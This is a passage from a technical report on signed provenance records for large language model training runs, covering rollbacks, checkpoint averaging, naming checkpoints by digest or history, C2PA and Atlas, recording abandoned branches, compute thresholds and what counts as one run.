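  500 → B → 750, 1000         (abandoned)
  500 → C → 750′, 1000′

Merge
  A → 250, 500, 750, 1000
  500, 750, 1000 → M → average
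```

Counting the segments that read a checkpoint is not a reliable way to identify a rollback. In the rollback, two segments read checkpoint 500, but if A had run straight through to step 1,000 and C had then loaded checkpoint 500, only C would have read it. A restart can also produce two readers. If B fails at step 600, before its first save, the next job has to load checkpoint 500 again. To distinguish a rollback from a restart, a verifier needs the order of the segments in time and the last step each one reached. It can then calculate how far the run went back.

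The accepted trajectory consists of the final model's ancestors, which are all the nodes with a path to it. It may include only part of a segment. For example, the 375B model's training rolled back from step 84,547 to step 82,000 in phase 1. If a single segment ran from before step 82,000 to step 84,547, its steps up to 82,000 belong to the accepted trajectory. Its last 2,547 steps, and the ten checkpoints it would have saved during them, form an abandoned branch. In general, the accepted part of a segment ends at its last checkpoint with a path to the final model.

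### Two checkpoints at step 199,500

*K2-Horizon* describes a more complicated episode later in the same phase of the 375B model's training. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped to roughly 18, about twenty times its usual level. The run went back to step 199,500 and resumed from there ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. A replay from step 196,000 then passed the affected steps without a spike, as did four later resumes from step 199,500.

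New spikes followed near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520. The run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500, and got past that last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The table below shows this account as nodes and edges. Each row lists one or more segments, the checkpoint they read, and the relevant checkpoints they wrote. The letters "a" and "b" distinguish checkpoints from the same step.

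| Segments | Read | Wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | An earlier checkpoint | 196,000 and 199,500a | Spike near step 199,555 |
| Q1 to Q10 | 199,500a | Nothing | Five spiked at steps 199,538 to 199,542 |
| R | 196,000 | 199,500b | Passed those steps without a spike |
| T1 to T4 | 199,500b | 200,000 and 200,500a (T4 only) | Passed those steps, but spikes followed further on |
| U1 to U41 or more | 200,500a | Nothing | Trouble near step 200,520 |
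| V | 200,000 | 200,500b and later checkpoints | Training continued |

Some of these edges are guesses, made by assuming that one job wrote both 196,000 and 199,500a, that none of the Q or U segments lasted until its next save, and that T4 was the job that reached step 200,500. The table also shows only one resume from step 200,000, although *K2-Horizon* mentions several. Signed records would replace all of these assumptions with digests.

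On this reading, the episode involved at least 58 segments, and only four of them contributed to the final model. The path runs from P through checkpoint 196,000 to R, then through 199,500b to T4, and then through 200,000 to V. At least 51 segments wrote no checkpoint.

The most important guess is that the four later resumes loaded 199,500b. The published account gives only the step number, which fits both checkpoints. The newer one, 199,500b, is much more likely because five of the six attempts that got far enough from the older one had failed. But if the jobs had loaded 199,500a, P's original version of steps 196,001 to 199,500 would be part of the final model's history and R would be an abandoned branch. Those steps cover about 117 billion tokens of training.

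A step number therefore cannot identify a checkpoint, even together with the phase. With a save every 250 steps, the replay from step 196,000 would have produced second versions of 14 checkpoints, and the replay from step 200,000 second versions of at least two more. If the job names each directory after its step, the new files may also have replaced the old ones, and only a digest would then show that the contents had changed.

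The two versions of step 199,500 probably differed in ways that affected training. Of the six attempts from 199,500a that reached step 199,538, five spiked by step 199,542. The replay that produced 199,500b passed that step without spiking, as did the four jobs that apparently loaded 199,500b. If every attempt used the same batches, the model's state at step 199,500 must have caused the different outcomes.

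The episode also shows why it helps to record the reason a segment stopped. One attempt from step 199,500 reached a loss above 9 at step 199,540 and ended at step 199,543. The K2 Team's loss monitor relaunches a run only after ten consecutive high losses, so something else, perhaps an engineer, probably ended that attempt. The team lets the monitor resume from the same checkpoint without limit, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer to roll back further. Many short segments with the same parent are therefore normal in this run's history, and a verifier shouldn't treat them as suspicious in themselves.

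### Checkpoints with several parents

So far, every segment has read at most one checkpoint. The start of the 375B model's mid-training breaks this pattern, because it used the average of four checkpoints from phase 2:

W = ¼ (W₂₃₅,₅₀₀ + W₂₃₇,₀₀₀ + W₂₃₈,₅₀₀ + W₂₄₀,₀₀₀).

Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training so that the weights settle. The K2 Team kept it at its peak and averaged late checkpoints instead, which has a similar effect. It averaged four checkpoints spaced 4,000 steps apart for the 3.7B and 7B models, and six spaced 5,000 steps apart for the 32B and 36B models. Only the 0.9B model, whose learning rate did fall during pre-training, started mid-training from a single checkpoint.

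The job that computes an average does no training, so strictly it is not a segment. The simplest solution is to give it the same kind of node, with zero training steps and a merge label. The node for the 375B model has four incoming edges and one outgoing edge. Its record should list the digest of each parent's weights, the share each contributed, and the number format of the calculation, since different rounding would give a different digest.

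A record that allows only one parent per node cannot describe an average of checkpoints. If it listed only the checkpoint at step 240,000, the other three-quarters of the average would have no recorded origin.

The four checkpoints presumably lie one after another on the same trajectory, unlike the diverged branches that a merge usually combines in a software project. The one at step 235,500 would then be both a direct parent of the average and an ancestor of the other three parents. The paths from it to the average split and rejoin without forming a cycle.

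The 375B model's post-training includes another merge. The K2 Team trained five specialist models from the final mid-training checkpoint, each with reinforcement learning on a different kind of task, and then merged their weights. All five branches contributed to the result, so branching alone is not evidence that the developer abandoned a branch.

There are now 20 paths from the merged model back to the checkpoint at step 235,500 (five specialists times four averaged checkpoints). A verifier that followed every path separately would check the earlier history 20 times, so it should keep a list of the nodes it has already visited.

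Defining the accepted trajectory by ancestry also works in the unusual case where a developer rolls back a run but later averages in a checkpoint from the abandoned branch. That checkpoint and the training that led to it are then correctly included as ancestors of the final model, because they contributed to its weights.

An average is easier to check than a training segment, because anyone with all four sets of weights can recompute it and compare the digests. The developer has to keep all four, and should publish them if outsiders are to do the check. The verifier's policy determines whether the result still counts as the product of one run.

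### Identical checkpoints

Digests distinguish 199,500a from 199,500b because the files differ. They cause trouble in the opposite situation, when two events produce identical files.

An exact replay is one way this can happen. Suppose segment B starts from checkpoint 500, saves checkpoint 750 and runs on to step 1,000, where the loss spikes. Segment C then starts from checkpoint 500 again. If the training software is fully deterministic, C's checkpoint at step 750 matches B's bit for bit. A graph that names checkpoints by digest alone would show one checkpoint written by both segments, and a verifier tracing the graph backwards could not tell which segment the final model came from. The resumes from step 199,500 evidently weren't exact replays, since the spikes began at different steps and one attempt had none there. But a developer with fully deterministic software could easily encounter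 this case.

A segment that changes nothing causes a worse problem because it can create a loop in the graph. If a job loads a checkpoint and saves it again before taking a step, the output may have the same digest as the input. The graph then leads from the checkpoint to the segment and back, so a simple backward walk might never end. A training step normally changes the digest because it advances the step counter, which is part of the full training state. But a digest that covers only the weights would also stay the same through a segment with a learning rate of zero. A longer loop can form if an engineer converts a checkpoint from 800 shards to 400 and later back to 800, because the last version may be identical to the first.

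The rules for valid PROV histories address both problems. According to W3C, two activities can generate the same entity only if they do so at the same moment. This makes sense for one event described at two levels of detail. For example, the checkpoint at step 210,000 was the output of both phase 1 as a whole and the last segment within it. In *Unique generation events and activities*, Miles (2012) objected to a draft of the rules that did not allow such descriptions. An exact replay does not meet the condition, because B and C wrote their files at different times.

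PROV can represent the replay with two entities. Moreau and Missier explain that one artifact may correspond to several entities. In their example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the "car in Boston" and the "car in Cambridge" can be different entities. Similarly, "checkpoint 750 from B" and "checkpoint 750 from C" can be different entities with the same digest.

The loop violates PROV's rules only if the record explicitly states that the output derives from the input. W3C then requires the output to be generated strictly later than the input, which is impossible if they are the same entity. But PROV does not infer derivation just because an activity used one thing and generated another. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. A loop recorded with only read and write edges could therefore pass PROV's checks, so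 a verifier of training runs should be stricter and reject any directed cycle.

A PROV checker might also miss the replay, because it compares the order of events and ignores clock times. The verifier should check separately that each checkpoint node has exactly one writer.

### Naming a checkpoint by its history

Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, avoids loops by making the name of each saved version of a project, or commit, depend on the commit's whole history. The name is a hash of the project's files, the names of the parent commits, the author, the time and a message.

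A checkpoint could get a similar name. If D(c) is the digest of checkpoint c and p₁ to pₖ are the checkpoints that the segment read, its history-based name would be

h(c) = H(D(c), h(p₁), …, h(pₖ)).

This removes the loop. A segment that changes nothing now gives its output a new name, because the hash covers the input's name. To create a loop, someone would have to find a name that is the hash of data containing that same name, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

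The formula doesn't solve the problem of exact replays, however. B and C both started from checkpoint 500 and wrote identical files, so their checkpoints at step 750 have the same contents, the same parent and the same name. Two Git commits with the same files and parents normally differ only because their authors, times or messages do. A training record needs something similar, and the job identifier j is the obvious choice:

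h(c) = H(D(c), j, h(p₁), …, h(pₖ)).

Each job must have its own identifier, and the launcher must never reuse one after a crash.

Both kinds of name have uses that the other lacks:

| | Content only | Content, job and parents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with only the files can compute the name | Yes | No |
| Identical files always have the same name | Yes | No |
| An exact replay gets its own node | No | Yes |
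| A segment that changes nothing creates a loop | Yes | No |
| The name commits the developer to one history | No | Yes |

The last row matters if the developer might want to change its account of how a checkpoint was produced. Suppose two signed records both list the same checkpoint as an output, but one describes training on licensed data and the other on pirated books. The next segment's record contains the checkpoint's digest, which matches both records. A history-based name ties the next segment to one of the two jobs, but doesn't cover everything in that job's record. The next record commits to the full account only if it includes a hash of the signed statement itself.

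A practical record can combine these approaches. The content digest lets existing in-toto tools match outputs to inputs. The job identifier separates identical checkpoints, and a hash of the statement that the launcher signed when the checkpoint was saved fixes the history. In the example record of the segment that began at step 82,001, the entry for the parent would grow to this:

```json
{
  "name": "parent",
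  "digest": {"sha256": "9a41..."},
  "writtenBy": "375b-phase1-0106",
  "checkpointStatement": {"sha256": "83dc..."}
}
```

No standard defines these extra fields. The hash refers to the individual checkpoint's statement because the full segment record may not exist yet. One job can load a checkpoint while the job that wrote it is still running, for instance to test a different data mixture. The checkpoint's statement has to contain its own job identifier and the same information about its parent so that the chain can continue backwards.

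Chaining statements makes corrections awkward. If an engineer finds a mistake in an early statement and signs a new version, the hash changes, but every later statement still depends on the old one. An error at step 82,000 of phase 1 would affect about 1,500 later checkpoints in pre-training alone. It is better to leave the original in place and sign a separate correction that refers to it.

A chain also does not stop a developer who holds all the keys from signing an entirely new history. It prevents undetected changes only if someone else has kept an earlier copy of a statement or its hash, for example in a public log.

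### Checkpoints as C2PA ingredients

The closest published guidance to a checkpoint graph comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches signed histories to photos and videos. C2PA calls whatever went into an asset its "ingredients". Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* advises developers to treat each checkpoint as a separate asset, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. The aim is to let users trace several releases of a model to the checkpoint they share. If a developer has no intermediate checkpoints, or won't release versions based on them, C2PA considers a record of the final model sufficient.

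This produces a graph whose edges run directly from one checkpoint to the next, with no segment nodes. It can represent a rollback, since two checkpoints may list the same ingredient. But a job that ends before its first save produces no asset, so the graph omits it. Of the 58 or more segments in the episode around step 199,500, at least 51 would be missing. The graph would also have no natural place to record a segment's last step or the reason it stopped.

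An average of several checkpoints is harder to represent. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients*, a guide to the software for producing these records, lists three relationships between an ingredient and an asset. "parentOf" means that the asset is a new version of the ingredient, "componentOf" that the ingredient is one of its parts, and "inputTo" that the ingredient went into a computation that produced the asset. An asset can have at most one parent, so the average of four checkpoints can't list all four as parents. "inputTo" seems the best fit, but a verifier that followed only "parentOf" links would then stop at the average before reaching pre-training. The AI guidance doesn't specify which relationship to use for averages. It covers fine-tuning and leaves ensembles, in which several models produce an output together, for later.

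The same software copies each ingredient's signed history into the new asset. With 1,800 checkpoints on the accepted trajectory, the last one would contain the records of all the others, and the run would store about 1.6 million copies in total. At 558 bytes each, the size Gan and Ghodsi measured for a signed statement, the copies would take up 0.9 gigabytes, much less than a single checkpoint. Real C2PA records may be larger.

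A verifier has to check every checkpoint's record in turn, because carrying the records along doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked them. The software validates an ingredient when somebody adds it, but the Content Authenticity Initiative warns that an asset can pass validation even if one of its ingredients would fail.

### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, builds on the C2PA format and adds a stronger chain. A monitoring program runs next to each stage of a model's development, hashes all of the stage's inputs and outputs, and signs a statement about the transformation. The statement also includes the hash of the statement for each input that passed verification. A history-based checkpoint name needs this same link between statements, and a training segment could serve as one such transformation.

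Atlas runs the stage inside a trusted execution environment, which uses processor features to isolate code from the rest of the machine and produce signed evidence of what is running. The signing key comes from this environment, so a verifier that trusts the hardware doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word. Atlas records the statements in an append-only log, which makes later changes detectable.

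The prototype's two case studies covered the fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in all their tests, and they attribute the BERT pipeline's overhead mainly to producing the signed records. Reusing earlier results and checking in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

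These results are encouraging for small jobs, but they are little evidence about a run like the 375B model's. The reranker tests used base models with about two billion weights. Spoczynski and colleagues call the measurements preliminary, and they leave coordinating several protected machines during training and keeping records for combinations of models to future work. They also note that support for attesting GPUs, which do nearly all the computation in a large run, is still limited.

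The available software is also at an early stage. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide* describes commands for linking signed records, checking a link and exporting the graph, but these records cover models, datasets, software and evaluations, with no separate type for a training job. If a developer uses the public log, it stores only each record's hash, signature and certificate, so the developer has to keep the full records to be able to rebuild the graph. The underlying library, *atlas-c2pa-lib* (2025), comes with a warning that it is not yet stable enough for production use. A developer could still chain statements as Atlas does without using the software, because this only requires one more hash in each segment record.

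## Recording branches abandoned after a rollback

A verifier who traces a finished model back to its initialisation follows only the accepted trajectory, so a developer could leave every abandoned branch out of the graph without breaking that path. No published standard appears to specify whether developers should record these branches, or in how much detail.

### Spikes on discarded branches

For the 375B model, the discarded branches contain more of the loss spikes than the accepted trajectory does. *K2-Horizon* finds spikes by comparing the loss at each step with its recent median:

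z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and that median. A spike episode begins when z rises above 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. The K2 Team calculated the median and MAD from the accepted trajectory and also used them for the discarded branches, so spikes are defined the same way on both.

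The counts for pre-training are below. The rates in the last two columns follow from the counts and the length of each accepted trajectory.

| Pre-training run | Episodes, accepted | Episodes, discarded | Discarded share | Accepted per 100,000 steps | All per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3% | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 21% | 36.6 | 46.3 |
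| 32B | 100 | 5 | 5% | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 9% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 39.5 | 127.1 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 29.6 | 45.4 |

On the accepted trajectory alone, phase 1 of the 375B model was about as stable as the 7B model's run. With the discarded branches included, its spike rate was nearly three times as high. The run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times, and a spike was counted again each time a new attempt ran into it, so some of the 184 episodes are repeats of the same problem.

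The 32B model, by contrast, had 13 rollbacks but only five spike episodes on discarded branches, so at least eight rollbacks discarded no spike. Something else must have prompted them, and the loss curve can't show what it was.

For the team's previous model, which has 70 billion weights, *K2-V2* (2025) describes joining the checkpoints that led to the final model into a "clean" run and analysing the abandoned branches alongside it. The analysis kept only the branches whose loss deviated significantly from the clean run before they ended. That filter makes sense in a study of loss spikes, but a training record shouldn't use it, because a developer can abandon a branch for reasons that don't affect the loss. During mid-training of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, for example, scores on one knowledge benchmark fell by about 28 percentage points without a loss spike and recovered by the next evaluation.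 A less patient developer might have rolled the run back, and the filter would have removed the abandoned branch.

### Whether a discarded branch affects the final model

The main argument against recording these branches is that they leave no trace in the product. A rollback reloads an earlier training state, which replaces every number the branch produced. The weights at the end of the next segment are

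w = F(c, d, r),

where c is the checkpoint it loaded, d is the data and settings it used, and r stands for small numerical differences between runs. The abandoned branch isn't among the inputs.

This argument is arithmetically correct, and for many breaks it is sufficient. If a processor fails and the next job repeats the lost steps with the same data and settings, the lost steps provide no information about the final model. But the argument fails if the developer chose d because of what happened on the branch.

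According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), when the loss spiked during training of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, its developers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped data. The failed branches therefore determined which data the final model did not see at those points, even though none of their weights survived.

Suppose the 375B model's run had skipped 300 batches after a rollback. The next segment's record would show a jump of 1,228,800 sequences in the data, or about 10 billion tokens. A verifier could see the jump, but would need the abandoned branch's log to check that the loss had spiked there.

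A failed run can also change the settings used in later runs. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that some training runs of MIST, a family of models for chemistry, had spikes from which the model never recovered. The developers couldn't trace the spikes to any particular training example, but they prevented them by normalising the data before it entered certain layers and by lowering an optimizer setting. The corrected run was separate from the run that spiked, so the failed run would not be an ancestor of the resulting model, even though it helped determine that model's design.

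Developers run some branches only to choose settings for the main run. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, describes methods that start several short branches from one checkpoint, each with a different batch size. After a fixed number of tokens, the developer picks the largest batch size whose loss is close to that of the smaller ones. The main run can then use that batch size even if the developer discards every trial branch.

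Repeated attempts can matter even if the data and settings stay the same. Around step 199,500, the K2 Team's run kept resuming until an attempt got past that point, which selects for attempts with a low loss. A developer could do the same with a benchmark or safety test by training ten versions of one stretch and keeping the one with the best score. If the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the best of ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck. If the graph omitted the other nine versions, readers couldn't tell the result from an ordinary run.

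A stronger version of the no-trace argument is that the next segment's record already includes its data position and the digest of its configuration, so anyone can see what changed without looking at the branch. That is enough to reproduce the accepted trajectory, but an investigator who wants to know why the developer made the change needs the evidence on the abandoned branch to check the developer's stated reason.

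The data order can also change without a rollback. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes a system that skips an update when it detects a spike and mixes that update's data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate. The job keeps running throughout, so the graph contains no branch, and the skipped updates have to go in the segment's record or log.

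### Does skipping batches work?

A recent experiment raises doubts about the reason developers give for skipping data. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small language models at learning rates high enough to cause fast spikes, in which the loss jumps and then recovers. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and returned the optimizer to one of its previous two states, but this only delayed the spikes.

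Other tests in the same study suggest that the batches weren't the cause. During one spike, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" and gave the correct ending so little probability that the loss on that token was 610. When the researchers replaced the preceding token, "Command", with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instability lies in the weights and the optimizer state, and that filtering out data doesn't address the cause.

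If large runs behave the same way, skipping batches withholds data from the model without fixing the problem. The accepted trajectory would show only the skips, so a reader would need the records of abandoned branches to see how often spikes returned after a skip.

However, the experiment is limited evidence about large runs. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and the learning rates were around 0.1, hundreds of times the 375B model's peak of 0.00014. Fast spikes became much rarer when the researchers gave the normalisation layers adjustable scaling factors, which many modern models have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not fully transfer to natural spikes in larger models. Going back one or two optimizer states is also a much smaller correction than a typical rollback. In the K2-Horizon episode, rolling back about 3,500 steps got the run past a spike after most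 attempts from the latest checkpoint had failed.

The cause of spikes in large runs is still an open question, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. This is another reason to keep records of discarded branches, because most of the spikes in phase 1 of the 375B model's training can be studied only there.

### The cost of one branch

The phase 1 rollback from step 84,547 to step 82,000 discarded 2,547 steps, of which 2,113 (83%) came before the loss began to climb. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 of the remaining 434 steps.

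Each step used 33,554,432 tokens, which gives

D = 2,547 × 33,554,432 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token, two for the model's prediction and four for working out how to change the weights. The 375B model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × (2.36 × 10¹⁰) × (8.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations.

By the same method, the accepted trajectory of pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The branch comes to about 0.6% of that.

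The total for all 40 rollbacks is much less certain, because *K2-Horizon* gives only their number and the deepest one in each phase. Every rollback went back more than 250 steps, so together they discarded at least 17,500 steps. If each had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the total would be about 164,000. The total is therefore between 4% and 36% of the accepted trajectory's 450,000 steps. The released training logs may narrow this range, but signed records with a first and last step for each segment would give the total directly.

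### Whether regulators count discarded compute

This total could matter to a regulator. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the figure. The hardware-based approach uses

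C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of processors, L the time they were in use, H their peak speed and U their average utilisation. The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some large models that use all their weights for every token, this simplifies to 6 × weights × training tokens.

An estimate based on the cluster's total running time includes an abandoned branch unless the developer subtracts it, whereas an estimate based on tokens could count either all the tokens the cluster processed or only those on the accepted trajectory. The guidelines' eight worked examples use overall GPU hours or token counts and do not adjust for discarded training.

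Whether an abandoned branch counts therefore depends on the annex's separate rules on what to estimate, not on the formulas. A developer should apply those rules before excluding anything. The European Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so it would be sensible to report the total with and without abandoned branches.

The 375B model's pre-training stays below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations whether or not the discarded compute is counted. Adding the most that the 40 rollbacks could have discarded brings the total to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Counting discarded compute could matter for a model just below the threshold.

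### Four ways to record a branch

When a segment ends, nobody knows for certain whether it will be part of the final model's history or an abandoned branch. If the launcher signs a record at the end of every segment, it will already have a full record of any branch that is later abandoned. The developer then has to decide how much of that record to keep and whom to show it to.

The simplest choice is to leave the branch out, which takes no storage and keeps failed attempts confidential. This is reasonable if the verifier only wants to know which data and settings produced the final weights. However, an investigator would have no record of the branch to examine, and a developer could try a stretch of training many times and report only the attempt it liked.

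Another choice is to list the branch's checkpoints as by-products of a segment on the accepted trajectory. This works best if one job produced both the accepted and abandoned parts, because the job's record then already lists the later checkpoints. The graph shows that none of them led to the final model.

The by-product approach is awkward if the branch ran as a separate job. Suppose segment A writes a checkpoint, segment B continues from it and fails, and segment C restarts from the same checkpoint. A's launcher may have signed its record before B began, in which case that record can't list B's files. C's record could list them, but C didn't make them. A list of files also doesn't show why the branch was abandoned, and an attempt that saved no checkpoint has nothing to list.

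A short signed stub avoids these problems. It contains the parent checkpoint's digest, the steps covered, the reason for stopping and the digest of the last checkpoint, if there is one. Each stub is roughly a kilobyte, so a thousand would take up about a megabyte. Stubs don't disclose the data, code or configuration, so a developer with trade secrets can use them to show a verifier how many attempts failed, how long they lasted and why they stopped. No existing attestation type appears to define such a stub, but in-toto's maintainers accept proposals for new types.

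A stub alone may not show why a rollback worked. After the K2 Team's run went back to step 82,000, the loss didn't spike again. A fully deterministic job with the same checkpoint, data and settings would have repeated the spike, so something must have been different. The K2 Team may have changed the data or settings, or small rounding differences may have been enough. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the data positions and configurations of the two attempts, which a stub doesn't contain.

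The developer can put a hash of the full record in the stub. An investigator who later asks for the full record can use the hash to check whether the developer has handed over the original. The full record should include a long random value, so that outsiders can't use the hash to test guesses about the record's contents.

The most thorough choice is to keep and share the full record, as for any other segment. The record is usually only a few kilobytes, plus the training log. The ten checkpoints on the branch that ended at step 84,547 would take up about 45 terabytes with their optimizer state, but the developer can delete them and keep the record. The digests would still identify a copy that turned up in a backup or another project.

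Full records suit open projects such as K2-Horizon, which already publishes its data and logs. They are also the best choice if someone might later ask whether the developer ever trained on a particular dataset. If that training happened only on an abandoned branch, neither the final weights nor the accepted trajectory would contain evidence of it.

| Choice | Storage per branch | Confidentiality | Use in an investigation | Resistance to selective reporting |
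|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | None | Highest | None | None |
| List it as a by-product | A few digests | High | Identifies saved files, but not the reason for dropping them | Weak |
| Signed stub | About 1 KB | Fairly high, since data and settings stay private | Gives the length and stated cause of each attempt | Good if every segment gets one |
| Full record | A few KB, plus the log | Low if published | Adds the data and settings | Good if every segment gets one |

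The condition in the last two rows matters because, if engineers choose which failures to record, the developer can still leave out the embarrassing ones. The launcher should therefore produce the record automatically each time a segment ends. To notice a missing record, a verifier also needs a closing record, which is a signed list of every segment the developer started.

### Attempts that saved no checkpoint

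One attempt from step 199,500 ended at step 199,543, after processing about 1.4 billion tokens. Its first checkpoint was due at step 199,750, so it saved none. This is a problem because an in-toto statement has to name the artifacts it is about, which would normally be the checkpoints that the segment wrote.

The subject field is mandatory, and every artifact listed in it needs a digest, but in-toto's specification doesn't specify whether the list may be empty. A developer who asked about this on GitHub noted that the format's machine-readable definition allows an empty list, but wasn't sure whether one would make sense or how to validate it.

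An empty subject list is likely to cause trouble with existing software, even if the specification permits it. The documentation for in-toto's Go library on pkg.go.dev lists an error with the message "at least one subject required", and another for a missing digest. A Sigstore library written in Rust also requires a non-empty subject list in the signing statements it checks, with a SHA-256 digest for the first artifact.

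The software would accept the parent checkpoint as the subject, but the graph would then show that checkpoint as both the attempt's input and its output, a loop that the verifier should reject.

The training log is a better subject because the attempt did produce it, but two logs can be identical. If several jobs crash before their first step and leave empty logs, those logs will all have the same digest. Because in-toto matches subjects purely by digest, a verifier could then mistake one attempt's record for another's.

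When a job ends, the launcher writes a small file with the job identifier, the parent checkpoint's digest, the last step, the exit code and the log's digest. Each file is unique because every job has its own identifier. The file has to be separate from the signed statement because a statement can't contain its own digest.

A stub for the attempt might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "end-of-job-record", "digest": {"sha256": "f07b..."}}
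  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:training-stub:v0",
  "predicate": {
    "jobId": "375b-phase1-0391",
    "parent": {"sha256": "3e6d..."},
    "phase": 1,
    "firstStep": 199501,
    "lastStep": 199543,
    "stopReason": "loss above 9, stopped by engineer",
    "lastCheckpoint": null,
    "fullRecord": {"sha256": "88a5..."}
  }
}
```

The steps and the high loss come from *K2-Horizon*. The job identifier, the digests and the engineer's role are invented, and the example again omits the line identifying the statement format. The empty `lastCheckpoint` field shows that the attempt saved no checkpoints, so a verifier should reject any later segment that lists the end-of-job record as its parent. The attempt's full record can use the same subject.

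A crash can cut the log short. In that case, the launcher should record the last step it can confirm and mark it as a minimum.

### A recommended default

For most developers, the best default is to have the launcher sign a full record and a stub for every segment, whatever the outcome. The developer keeps all the full records and logs. Outside verifiers receive the full records for segments that contributed to the final model and stubs for the rest. This takes very little storage and keeps the details of failed attempts private, but the developer can't rewrite those details without changing the hash in the stub.

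If a failed branch leads the developer to skip data or change a setting, the next segment's record should also include the hash of that branch's stub. An investigator can then find the evidence behind the change. The branch still isn't an ancestor of the final model, so the verifier should ignore this hash when tracing the accepted trajectory.

The developer should normally keep the abandoned branch's last checkpoint until engineers understand the failure, and can then delete it. *K2-V2* reports that the K2 Team's earlier monitoring system similarly backed up relevant checkpoints when it rolled a run back.

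An open project should publish the full records instead of stubs. If the training data or the reason for a rollback is disputed, a developer should also show an investigator the full record and keep the branch's last checkpoint until the dispute is over. Steps lost to an ordinary hardware fault need no extra stub if the verifier already has the full record of their segment, because that record gives the last step.

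A developer may leave abandoned branches out altogether only if it makes no claims about total compute, the number of attempts or the reasons for skipping data. In that case, it should state that the graph covers only the accepted trajectory.

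## Deciding which breaks leave it the same run

Developers define "run" differently. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts ten days of training on 1,000 GPUs as 28 runs, because it treats every restart as a new run. *K2-Horizon* treats the 375B model's pre-training as a single run, although the data changed and the optimizer state was lost partway through. A verifier has to choose a definition before testing whether a graph shows one run.

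### Three definitions

No published standard appears to define "one run" for signed training records, so the three definitions below are new proposals. Each compares two neighbouring segments, A and B, where B loads a checkpoint that A wrote.

- Exact: B starts with the full training state from the checkpoint and uses the same code and configuration as A.
- Declared: B starts with the same weights. Any other difference in the state, code or configuration is on a list of permitted changes, which the developer signed before B began.
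- Weights-only: B starts with the same weights, and everything else may differ.

If Δ is the set of things that changed, w stands for the weights and L is the list of permitted changes, the conditions are

exact: Δ = ∅

declared: Δ ⊆ L, where w ∉ L

weights-only: w ∉ Δ.

A graph shows one run under a given definition if every connection between segments on the accepted trajectory meets that definition. The declared definition is the same as the exact one if its list is empty, and the same as the weights-only one if its list allows everything except new weights. A verifier therefore learns little from a claim that a run meets the declared definition until they have read the list.

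The exact definition compares the resumed run with the checkpoint it starts from, not with A's last step, so even a rollback to a much earlier checkpoint can meet it. A rollback fails the definition only if someone changes something before resuming.

Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, gives an argument for treating an exact continuation as the same run. A training step depends only on the weights, the optimizer state, the learning rate and the batch of data. No training happens during a break, so a job that restores all four takes the same next step as if it had never stopped. Mitra makes an exception for the order of the data, because the test software recreated its data loader after each break. Restoring the full training state removes that exception, because that state includes the position in the data and the random-number state.

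In Mitra's single-GPU tests, a small language model reached exactly the same result with and without interruptions. An image classifier scored 87.3% with interruptions and 88.1% without, a gap Mitra attributes to data order. On a large cluster, rounding differences can make two continuations from the same checkpoint diverge, so the exact definition covers only what a segment starts with and doesn't guarantee identical final weights.

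Mitra also tested a learning-rate schedule that followed clock time, so the rate kept falling while the job was stopped. With such a schedule, a restart can change the learning rate without any edit to the configuration. A schedule that follows the step count, like K2-Horizon's, avoids this.

### Common breaks

The table applies the definitions to common breaks.

| Break | Exact | Declared | Weights-only |
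|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed machine with an identical one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving to a different type of processor | No | If listed | Yes |
| Changing the number of machines | No | If listed | Yes |
| Lowering the learning rate by hand | No | If listed | Yes |
| Skipping or re-inserting data by hand | No | If listed | Yes |
| Skipping or re-inserting data under a rule in the original code | Yes, if checkpoints include the data set aside | Yes, on the same condition, or if listed | Yes |
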